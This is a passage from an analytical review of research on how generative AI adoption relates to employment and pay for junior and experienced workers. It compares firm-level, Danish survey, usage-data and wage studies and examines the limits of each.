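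The main sample also excludes about 800 of the largest firms, to keep a few extreme cases from driving the estimates. The results hold when these firms are included, but Hosseini and Lichtinger assumed that all of these firms had adopted AI, because their job advertisements were too numerous to process.

Interest rates are another concern. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters had not cut employment more than other firms after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021. This is useful evidence, but rates rose much more slowly in that period than in 2022 and 2023.

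LinkedIn over-represents managers and professionals and under-represents office clerks, drivers and food service workers. The correlation between occupations' shares in the sample and in official statistics is only 0.37. This correlation barely changed between 2021 and 2025, so the uneven coverage probably didn't create the sudden decline in junior employment. People also add new jobs to their profiles late, which can make recent hiring look weaker than it was. The researchers downloaded the employment records again in April 2026 to reduce this problem.

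Even if the estimates are right, adopters employ too few junior workers to explain much of the national gap. They employ roughly 12% of the juniors in the sample, so a 9% decline at these firms lowers total junior employment by about 1%. They account for around 23% of junior jobs in highly exposed occupations, but even a 20% decline in those jobs would lower exposed junior employment across all firms by less than 5%. For AI to explain a gap close to the 19% in the ADP data, it would also have to reduce hiring at firms that this method counts as non-adopters.

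### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about AI instead of inferring its use from job advertisements. They surveyed people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The second survey had about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and employment.

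The study measures adoption mainly by whether an employer encourages chatbot use, which about 43% did. Where employers offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot at work, and 7% used one daily. Where employers provided all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Chatbot use is therefore common even without the employer's involvement, but it is much more common where employers support it.

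An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated average time savings of 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The small time savings make this less surprising, since a 3% saving would let an employer cut working hours by only about 3% if output stayed the same.

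The 2026 version rules out effects larger than 2% and looks more closely at early-career jobs. Chatbot users earn more than comparable non-users, as they did before ChatGPT. Workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not changed their total hours, hiring or dismissals relative to other workplaces, even when they also provide training and company chatbots.

Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing, but it did not fall more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment, and that share fell by around 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an effect of adoption larger than about 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces had adopted chatbots, adoption could directly explain at most $0.43\times0.33\approx0.14$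 points of the decline, or less than a quarter of it.

The bound also conflicts with the American result. A 9% fall in early-career employment at firms that adopt AI would lower its share by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish data. Hiring and firing costs are low in Denmark, as in the US, so strict employment protection is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

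About 85% of Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, which may explain why employment held up. Some also had new work because of AI, such as checking its output, writing rules for its use or, for teachers, detecting homework written by chatbots. But encouraging people to use a chatbot is a fairly mild form of adoption, and the data end in December 2024, so the study provides little evidence about firms that have since given whole jobs to AI agents.

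### Firms that pay for AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payments made through Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and handles bills, to track when firms started paying for AI and how much they bought. It links 21,559 US firms to Revelio's employment records, which run to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI.

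They divide adopters by spending per employee in those first months. The top third spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, and the rest spent $2.78. They compare each group with firms that adopted later and ended up in the same spending group, to avoid comparing adopters with very different firms.

| Average change over two years | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
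| Entry-level employment | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

The first column is consistent with AI being a complement to entry-level workers at firms that use it intensively, but cause and effect could easily run the other way. A startup that has just raised money will hire people and buy software at about the same time. Firms that adopted later are a better comparison than firms that never did, but the problem remains because a startup may adopt AI in the same month that it starts growing quickly.

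There is some reason to doubt these estimates. Heavy spenders' total employment had already diverged significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. The estimated effect then grows to about 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, although the last figure is based on few firms. These are large effects for software that initially cost $34 per employee per month. The gains are also concentrated in the information sector. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* describes the work as not final.

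Payroll studies can also miss freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms' spending on online freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT's release went on to adopt AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent only about three cents more on AI. This looks like substitution, but some firms may simply have needed less freelance work.

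### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that about 69% of firms use AI. In the US the figure was 78%, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), whose researchers took part in the study. American executives reported little effect of AI on employment or productivity so far. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and lower employment by 1.2% over the next three years.

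If those expectations are right, output would grow by about 1%, which is not enough to keep employment from falling. The figures cover all workers, so a small average decline could hide a large fall in junior hiring. The executives' forecasts may also be wrong.

### Changes in what employers advertise

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks exposed to AI were disappearing from advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted it. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) looked for similar changes among US employers in general, without identifying which ones use AI. They analyzed 9.4 million advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to estimate how much of the work in each advertised job AI could speed up.

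Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. Let $w_k$ be the share of advertisements for job type $k$ and $e_k$ its average exposure. The change in overall exposure is then

$$\Delta E=\underbrace{\sum_k \Delta w_k\,e_k}_{\text{reallocation}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\Delta e_k}_{\text{redesign}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \Delta w_k\,\Delta e_k}_{\text{interaction}}$$

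with $w_k$ and $e_k$ at their starting values. Suppose analysts and nurses each make up half of advertisements, with exposures of 0.6 and 0.2. Analysts then fall to 40% of advertisements and their exposure falls to 0.5. Average exposure drops from 0.40 to 0.32. Reallocation contributes −0.04, redesign −0.05 and the interaction +0.01.

From the third quarter of 2023 onward, reallocation accounted for 52% of the actual decline, redesign for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Employers changed junior jobs through a mix of all three, while for senior jobs reallocation accounted for 71%.

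The redesign of junior jobs is consistent with AI taking over some of their tasks. But advertisements for senior jobs were more exposed to AI on average and changed earlier, which does not fit the view that AI replaces only beginners. Average exposure also stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so other changes in hiring must explain at least the start of the decline.

### What could reconcile the results

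These studies use "adoption" to mean very different things:

| Study | Definition of an adopter | Share of firms or workplaces | Junior or early-career employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertised for someone to integrate generative AI | 3.7% | About −9% after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encourages chatbot use | 43% | No detectable change in its share |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spends at least $100 a month on AI | 26% | +12% at heavy spenders, no clear change at light ones |

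A firm that hires engineers to build AI into its systems may be trying to automate whole tasks, while a firm that encourages its staff to use chatbots may mostly be helping them do their existing jobs. The first kind of adoption is more likely to replace junior workers. Humlum and Vestergaard raise a different objection, that job advertisements may be a poor guide to whether people use general tools like chatbots.

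Hosseini and Lichtinger's study and the one by Kharazian and colleagues both define juniors as workers in the bottom two seniority levels of Revelio's data, so different definitions don't explain their opposite results for the United States. The comparison group doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the gains at firms that spend heavily on AI are even larger relative to firms that never adopted it.

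The type of firm probably matters more. Heavy spenders have only 27 employees on average, about 10 of them entry-level, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra person. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are about 20 times as large. When its costs fall, a small software company may win many more customers and need more workers to serve them. A big established firm may have less room to grow, so it needs fewer people to do the same work. Both results could therefore be true effects of AI. But selection could produce the same contrast, because startups were likely to grow anyway and large technology employers were likely to slow down after the pandemic boom.

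Researchers could test these explanations by applying both definitions to the same firms. If junior employment fell at large firms that advertised for integrators but not at similar firms that only bought subscriptions, the type of adoption would matter. If it fell equally at both, the firms' size or history would be the more likely reason.

The Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so it would still need an explanation. A weak economy could have reduced early-career hiring at all workplaces. Employers could also have stopped hiring because they expected to adopt AI later. Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot distinguish these causes if each affects both groups equally.

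## Does it matter whether AI is used to automate tasks or to assist people?

If AI reduces demand for beginners by taking over their work, their employment should fall more in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI than in those where people mostly work through tasks with it. Researchers can check this because Anthropic publishes data on how people use its Claude models.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

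The data are called the Anthropic Economic Index. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, describe the first version. They took a million conversations from one week in December 2024 and had Claude sort them into five types:

| Type | What the user does | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little further input | Automating |
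| Feedback loop | Reports results, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automating |
| Task iteration | Improves a piece of work with Claude over several rounds | Assisting |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Assisting |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check finished work | Assisting |

Claude could also answer that none of the types fit. Assisting use made up 57% of the conversations and automating use 43%.

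Claude also matched each work-related conversation to one of the tasks in the O\*NET database. The database has too many tasks to choose from at once, so Claude first picked one of 12 broad groups, then one of 474 narrower ones, then a single task. If several occupations shared a task, Handa and colleagues split its conversations equally among them. They dropped tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users.

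If an occupation has 200 conversations, of which 120 are automating, 60 are assisting and 20 are neither, its automating share is 60% and its assisting share is 30%. Accountants and auditors are among the occupations with the highest automating shares, and chief executives are among those with the highest assisting shares.

### Employment by type of use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked these shares to the ADP payroll records. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the occupations with the highest automating shares. The occupations with the highest assisting shares had no similar decline, and their employment growth was among the fastest.

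This comparison mixes the type of use with the amount. The average occupation in the group with the highest automating shares accounts for 0.73% of all Claude conversations, against 0.05% in the group with the lowest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore ran a regression that includes both shares and overall usage:

$$g_o=a+b_AA_o+b_CC_o+b_UU_o+e_o$$

Here $g_o$ is the growth in an age group's employment in occupation $o$ from November 2022 to June 2026. $A_o$ is the automating share, $C_o$ the assisting share and $U_o$ overall usage, all measured in standard deviations. The coefficient $b_A$ is the difference in growth between two occupations that are one standard deviation apart in automating share but equal in the other two measures.

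The table gives $b_A$ and $b_C$ in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. The "later" columns combine the index releases of September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

| Age | Automating, March 2025 | Automating, later | Assisting, March 2025 | Assisting, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 (1.8) | −8.4 (1.4) | +1.6 (2.1) | −1.0 (1.9) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 (1.3) | −4.1 (1.1) | +1.0 (1.9) | −0.2 (1.5) |
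| 31–34 | −1.7 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.9) | +1.4 (1.5) | −0.1 (1.3) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.8) | +0.4 (1.4) | −1.2 (1.0) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (1.0) | −0.8 (0.8) | +2.4 (1.0) | +2.4 (0.8) |
| 50+ | −0.6 (0.9) | −0.4 (0.7) | +1.5 (0.8) | +1.4 (0.6) |

Among the youngest workers, employment growth is about 10 points lower where automating use is one standard deviation higher. This estimate is more than five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The gap shrinks quickly with age and is close to zero for workers over 40.

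More assisting use is associated with about 2.4 points higher growth at ages 41 to 49 and about 1.5 points at 50 and over. These gains are much smaller than the losses among young workers, and the estimate for the oldest group is only marginally significant in the March 2025 release. In that release, one standard deviation more *overall* usage is associated with 3.7 points lower growth at 50 and over, which is more than the gain associated with assisting use. So the results don't show that older workers do better wherever AI use is high.

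For young workers, the amount of AI use matters less than the type. In two estimates, overall usage one standard deviation higher is associated with employment growth 2 to 3 points lower at ages 22 to 25, but neither result is statistically significant. However, this age group's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the highest Claude usage relative to their labor force.

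The later releases also cover Anthropic's API, which lets companies' software send requests to Claude directly. Using them leaves the results for automating use almost unchanged, but young workers' employment no longer clearly holds up better where assisting use is more common, and the regression estimate for these workers goes from slightly positive to slightly negative. The data therefore support a link between automating use and fewer young workers better than they support the idea that assisting use protects them. Both versions of the analysis use the same employment figures, so the later one is not an independent confirmation.

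### Codified and tacit knowledge

One explanation for the age pattern is that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Language models learn largely from text, so they should be best at what textbooks and manuals teach. For example, Claude can apply the reporting rules that a new accountant knows. An accountant with twenty years of practice may also know which client's numbers to check again, and will have more time to check them if AI applies the rules quickly.

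To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles in the ADP records. It scored each job from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and, separately, for tacit knowledge. The instructions gave mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical work as examples of tacit knowledge. The researchers averaged the scores by occupation and split the occupations into high and low on each measure. (That is the procedure in the paper's appendix. The main text describes something different, with required education standing in for codified knowledge, and work experience and on-the-job training standing in for tacit knowledge.)

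Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high scores for codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations with high scores for tacit knowledge. Both results fit the hypothesis, but only the result for tacit knowledge remains significant after controlling for the share of workers with a college degree. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

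The result for tacit knowledge is statistically stronger, but its connection to AI is less clear. The comparison sorts occupations by type of knowledge, not by AI use, and much work that depends on practice, such as repairing machines, involves little generative AI. If AI were raising demand for tacit knowledge, experienced employment should grow fastest in high-tacit occupations where people use AI, so testing for that would be more informative.

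Valdes-Bobes's *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets* (2025) ran a different test with data on Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. The automation score for a work activity combines how fully Copilot completes the activity with how much of the activity Copilot affects. The augmentation score, meant to measure use that assists people, is how often people use Copilot for the activity. If the hypothesis is right, occupations that require more experience should score lower on automation and higher on augmentation.

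Contrary to the hypothesis, one standard deviation more required experience and training went with an automation score 8.4 points higher and an augmentation score 0.27 points lower. Both differences are less than a tenth of a standard deviation of the scores. Education had a much larger effect, adding 42.5 points to the automation score, which fits the part of the hypothesis about codified knowledge.

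This is weak evidence against the tacit-knowledge half of the argument. How often workers use AI is a poor measure of whether it complements them, and the study has no employment results by age. Its 107,901 observations come from only 738 occupations, repeated across industries and places, so the estimates are less certain than they look. Valdes-Bobes calls the results preliminary, and parts of the paper are still unwritten.

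### Problems with the usage data

The labels describe conversations rather than demand for workers. If a consultant works through a report with Claude and finishes it in half the time, that counts as assistance, but the firm may still need fewer consultants. Automation can also help the worker, as when a manager hands expense forms to Claude and may have more time for work that only the manager can do. Handa and colleagues make a similar point about automating simple tasks.

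The two labels are also hard to separate. When a programmer keeps pasting error messages into the chat, the index counts this as automation, even though the programmer is still involved. Users may also rewrite Claude's answers elsewhere, which Anthropic can't see. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each O\*NET task by its more common type of use, so one task counts as assisting because 48.2% of its conversations were assisting and 47.9% were automating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid that problem by using the shares themselves, but an occupation's position can still change a lot between releases. They list supervisors of office staff as an example of high automating use in the March 2025 release and of high assisting use in the later ones.

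Claude also mislabels some conversations. When people checked 150 of them, they agreed with Claude's label for the type of use in 90.7% of cases and found the assigned task acceptable in 86%. Random errors of this size would usually weaken the estimated relationships, so they are unlikely to have created the result for young workers.

A bigger problem is that the users' occupations are unknown. A question about diet counts toward dietitians even if the person asking is just planning dinner. Anthropic (2026) reports that in February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website, were personal and 12% were for coursework. The first release also left out business customers, whose use probably matters most for hiring.

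Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots. The basic decline among young workers doesn't depend on Claude data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five other exposure measures, including one based on Bing Copilot conversations, and each showed employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falling by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But their split between automating and assisting use comes only from Anthropic's data.

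Whether people delegate to AI or work with it depends on the person as well as the task. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and delegated less than newer users. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 shows that people also delegated more in countries where adoption was low, with the mix of tasks held constant. An occupation may therefore have a high automating share partly because people asking about its tasks are new to AI.

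The decline in junior hiring could also have caused the automating use. The employment changes start in November 2022, but the usage data start in December 2024. If a firm stops hiring juniors because its budget is tight, its senior staff may give the leftover routine work to Claude. Usage data from before the decline would help rule this out, but little could exist because ChatGPT had only just come out when the decline began.

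The shares also keep changing. Automating use overtook assisting use on Claude.ai in August 2025, but assisting use led again by the next report, 52% to 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Automating use still dominated API traffic. Coding has been moving from the website, where people more often work alongside Claude, to the API, where use is more automated. Whether a programmer's use of AI looks more like assistance or automation can therefore depend on which product the data cover.

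### AI's progress on work that needs judgment

The codified and tacit hypothesis assumes that AI is weak at what people learn through practice. The instructions for the tacit score include complex problem solving and decision making among the skills that take experience, but AI has improved a lot at some of this work.

One example is experiment design, which researchers usually learn by running many experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Participants only planned experiments and interpreted results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip, and at least two experts tried each of the eight problems.

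Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert attempt. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

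The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another model in the study, rarely repeated an experiment. The models didn't invent any new methods in the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, but neither did the experts.

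The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which most senior work lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal didn't test whether models can choose which problems to work on, and the evidence on that ability is less favorable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals.

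These results suggest that the important distinction may be between work with and without fast, clear feedback, rather than between codified and tacit knowledge. When a computer can score a model's attempts, developers can train the model by trial and error, which is a kind of practice. This is much harder for managing a client relationship, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

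If so, experience protects workers less in some occupations than the hypothesis implies, and the protection may not last. A first sign would be a stronger link between using AI to automate tasks and falling employment among older workers. In the payroll data to June 2026, that link is still below 2 points per standard deviation at ages 35 to 40 and smaller above age 40.

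## Are experienced workers gaining demand, or only being spared?

Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held up since 2022, and in some age groups it has grown. This is not enough to show that AI has raised demand for experience. In the ADP records, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds grew about as fast in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, which is what one would expect if AI had no effect on these workers.

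AI complements experienced workers only if demand for them is higher than it would have been without AI. If AI can't do their work and doesn't change how much of it firms need, they are only being spared. As AI improves and spreads, workers it complements should gain more, but workers it only spares gain nothing from the improvement and may lose out once AI can do more of their work.

Nobody can observe demand for workers directly, but employment and pay together give some clues. The table shows the usual explanations for changes in a group's employment and pay relative to other workers.

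| Employment | Pay | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Employers want more of these workers |
| Falls | Falls | Employers want fewer of them |
| Rises | Falls | More people are able or willing to do the work |
| Falls | Rises | Fewer people are able or willing to do the work |

If AI complements experience, the employment and pay of experienced workers should both grow faster in more exposed occupations.

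### Employment in the middle and at the top of the exposure ranking

The best sign of a gain in the ADP records is among workers aged 41 to 49. Their employment grew 6.5 percentage points more in the second most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (standard error 3.0). The difference is 5.8 points (standard error 2.3) when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the larger set of firms with records since 2021. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

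In the most exposed fifth, however, the lead was smaller and not distinguishable from zero in either set of firms. The middle fifth of occupations also had a 6.5-point lead, though it was estimated less precisely. If AI were raising demand for experience, the lead should grow with exposure instead of peaking halfway up. Perhaps AI also replaces some experienced workers in the most exposed jobs, which would cancel out the gain there. But something unrelated to AI could equally have favored the occupations in the middle.

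Workers over 50 have the most experience, but they show no clear lead in any fifth. The result for ages 41 to 49 is also one of 24 estimates (each of the four more exposed fifths compared with the least exposed, for six age groups), and about one in 20 such estimates would look significant even if AI had no effect.

Controlling for the education levels of occupations cuts the 6.5-point lead to 3.5 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work raises it to 5.4 points, but the standard error grows to 4.4, so the data are consistent with a sizable gain, no gain or a small loss.

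Other employment evidence is similarly inconclusive. Workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where people mostly use AI for assistance, and at firms that adopted AI, senior employment kept growing on the trend it had followed since 2015.

### Senior hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, counted new hires in Revelio's résumé data for four countries. The table compares average monthly hires in 2023–25 with those in 2017–19. Entry-level and junior positions are Revelio's bottom two seniority levels, and all higher levels count as senior.

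| Country | Entry-level hires | Junior hires | Senior hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −29.0% | −25.6% | +5.2% |
| United Kingdom | −22.5% | −21.8% | +15.3% |
| Australia | −23.9% | −21.3% | +12.6% |
| Canada | −14.3% | −12.3% | +20.6% |

Senior hiring rose in absolute terms in all four countries. The increases are slightly larger when Lambert and Schindler hold the mix of occupations fixed, so a shift toward occupations that employ more senior people does not explain them.

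In the United States, though, senior hiring rose much less than entry-level and junior hiring fell. Employers made about 28,000 more senior hires a month than before and about 316,000 fewer entry-level and junior hires. The senior share of hires rose from 32% to 41%, but it would have reached 40% even if senior hiring had not grown. A rising senior share can therefore be mistaken for growing demand for experience when employers have mainly cut entry-level and junior hiring.

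These counts cover all occupations, so they don't show whether senior hiring grew more where AI exposure is high. The comparison also starts before the pandemic, so other changes over several years could have affected hiring. And a hire doesn't necessarily add a job, since it may only be a senior engineer moving from one company to another.

### How automation can raise pay and cut employment

Employers who want more experienced workers should bid up their wages, but rising pay is not conclusive evidence of rising demand, because pay can also rise in an occupation that is losing jobs. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains how this happens.

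Their theory rests on two assumptions. Workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, but none above it. And a job is a bundle, so whoever holds it must be able to do every task in it that a machine does not do. The effect of automation then depends on which tasks it removes:

- If automation removes the *inexpert* tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people are qualified for it, so pay rises and employment falls.
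- If automation removes the *expert* tasks, people who lacked that expertise can now do the job. More of them enter, so employment rises and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two occupations in which computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost their more specialized tasks, such as working out prices, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking. The table shows pay as the average real hourly wage.

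| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

To test the theory on 303 occupations, they measured expertise by the wording of task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. A task counts as more expert if its description uses words that are rare in everyday English and belong to a particular field. They then compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

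When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. An occupation whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment. Gaining or losing tasks shifts the demand for workers, while a change in required expertise shifts the supply of people who can do the job.

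If AI takes over the simple parts of an exposed occupation, higher pay among the workers who remain may reflect a smaller pool of qualified people rather than higher demand for them. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment may have fallen because product demand did not grow enough, a possibility their model rules out by assumption.

### Which skills keep their value

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, also treat jobs as bundles of tasks, but they don't rank workers from less to more expert. In their model, one person may be good at analyzing records and poor with clients, and another may be the reverse. The pay of worker $i$ in occupation $o$ is

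$$\log w_{io}=\mu_o+\sum_{\tau}a_{o\tau}\,s_{i\tau}$$

where $a_{o\tau}$ is the weight of task $\tau$ in the occupation and $s_{i\tau}$ is the logarithm of the worker's skill at it. The term $\mu_o$ covers everything that affects all workers in the occupation equally. When AI takes over a task, its weight drops to zero and the weights of the other tasks rise.

Suppose a job is half record-keeping and half client work. One worker has a skill of 1.44 with records and 1 with clients, and a colleague has the reverse. Both start with the same pay, because $\sqrt{1.44\times1}=1.2$ for each. If AI takes over the record-keeping, pay depends only on client skill, so the record specialist's pay falls by 17% and the colleague's rises by 20%, before any change in $\mu_o$.

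Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET into 38 types and used a long-running survey of careers to estimate how skill at each type varies between people. They then simulated the full automation of processing and analyzing records. In the simulation, average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, largely because different people now held the jobs. Workers who held those jobs before the automation lost pay on average, though those who stayed did much better than those who left. The largest gains went to newcomers whose weakness with records had previously kept them out.

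By this account, experience is valuable only if it is in the tasks that AI leaves to people. Camner McKay (2026) points out in *How much of your job will AI take over?* that skill at processing information generally takes years of education, training or practice to acquire. If AI takes over that work, a person with twenty years of experience in it may lose more than a beginner does.

The simulation probably exaggerates how often people change occupations. In the model, only 18% of workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey, because the model has no barriers to switching. With less movement, newcomers would contribute less to the rise in average pay. The results are also projections of what automating one type of task could do, not measurements of AI's effects since 2022.

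### The Dallas Fed wage study

Davis's 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, is the most direct attempt to find complementarity between AI and experience in recent wage data. Davis argues that tasks requiring codified knowledge are the expert part of a beginner's job but the inexpert part of an experienced worker's. AI that can do these tasks could therefore make a beginner's skills obsolete while freeing an experienced colleague for more valuable work.

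This borrows from Autor and Thompson, but their predictions don't transfer easily. If AI removes the expert part of entry-level jobs, more people should be able to do them, so entry-level employment should rise and pay should fall. But employment of young workers fell. The theory fits better if entry-level and experienced workers belong to a single occupation. AI would then remove the simple work, and beginners would no longer qualify because the remaining work takes more expertise. Experienced workers would earn more, but the occupation would employ fewer people.

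One industry appears at first to match this description closely. The table shows changes since late 2022, with pay measured as average weekly wages, not adjusted for inflation.

| | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| All US workers | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

Computer systems design is unusual, however. Across the most exposed tenth of industries, pay grew only one percentage point more than it did nationally.

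Davis then looked at 205 occupations and found no overall relationship between AI exposure and pay growth. Gains in some occupations could be offsetting losses in others, so Davis let the relationship vary with the experience premium. Davis uses the premium as a proxy for tacit knowledge, reasoning that employers pay a lot for experience in jobs where workers learn a lot through practice. The median premium is 40%, but it is below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

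In simplified form, the regression is

$$g_o=a+b\,E_o+c\,(E_o\times P_o)+e_o$$

where $g_o$ is annual pay growth in occupation $o$ since late 2022, $E_o$ is its AI exposure in standard deviations, and $P_o$ is its experience premium. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation changes pay growth by $b+cP_o$, so the change is $b$ where experience earns nothing extra. If $c$ is positive, exposure looks better for pay where the premium is higher. Davis reports these estimates:

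| Experience premium | Change in pay growth per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 points |
| 40% (median) | −0.05 points |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 points |

The first two rows imply that $c$ is about 0.006 for each percentage point of premium. The estimated effect is therefore positive only when the premium exceeds about 49%, which is above the median. In more than half of the occupations, then, higher exposure goes with slightly slower pay growth.

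The estimate at a zero premium is clearly negative, while the one at the median is indistinguishable from zero. Davis calls a positive effect at high premiums likely. These effects are all small. Average pay growth across the 205 occupations was 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend, about ten times the gain at the 90th percentile.

### A raise that nobody received

Davis's data track average pay in each occupation, and an average can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose half of a firm's staff are juniors earning $60,000 and half are seniors earning $100,000. The average is $80,000. If the junior share falls to 40%, the average becomes

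$$0.4\times60{,}000+0.6\times100{,}000=84{,}000$$

which is 5% more, although every salary is the same as before.

The average also doesn't show why the junior share fell. If the firm started with 60 juniors and 60 seniors, it could reach a 40% junior share by employing 20 fewer juniors or 30 more seniors. Average pay is $84,000 in both cases, but the firm's demand for seniors rose only in the second.

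This is a particular problem for the Dallas regression, because losing juniors raises average pay more in occupations with a higher experience premium. If a share $s$ of workers are juniors paid $w_J$, and seniors earn a premium $P$, average pay is $w_J[1+P(1-s)]$. When the junior share falls from 50% to 40%, average pay changes as follows:

| Experience premium | Rise in average pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
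| 40% | 3.3% |
| 67% (the example above) | 5.0% |
| 100% | 6.7% |

If AI exposure reduced junior hiring everywhere and had no effect on seniors, average pay would still grow faster in exposed occupations with high experience premiums than in those with low ones. Davis attributes this pattern to complementarity.

A change in the mix of workers is unlikely to explain everything, though. If the whole 5% fall in computer systems design jobs had come from juniors in a workforce like the one above, average pay would have risen by only 1.3%, but the industry's pay growth beat the national rate by about nine percentage points. Most of that lead must come from actual raises or from a much larger change in who works there, such as firms hiring highly paid engineers while cutting support staff. A change in mix could more easily explain the one-point lead for the most exposed tenth of industries, since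 a fall in the junior share from 50% to 48% would be enough. But a change in mix can't slow pay growth where the premium is zero, so the negative estimate there needs another explanation.

Autor and Thompson had the same difficulty separating changes in the pay of people who stayed in an occupation from changes in who worked there. They found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

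### Pay for people who stay and people who join

Payroll records can avoid much of this problem because they follow individuals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates across age groups and levels of AI exposure. They then looked separately at workers who stayed with the same employer and at new hires.

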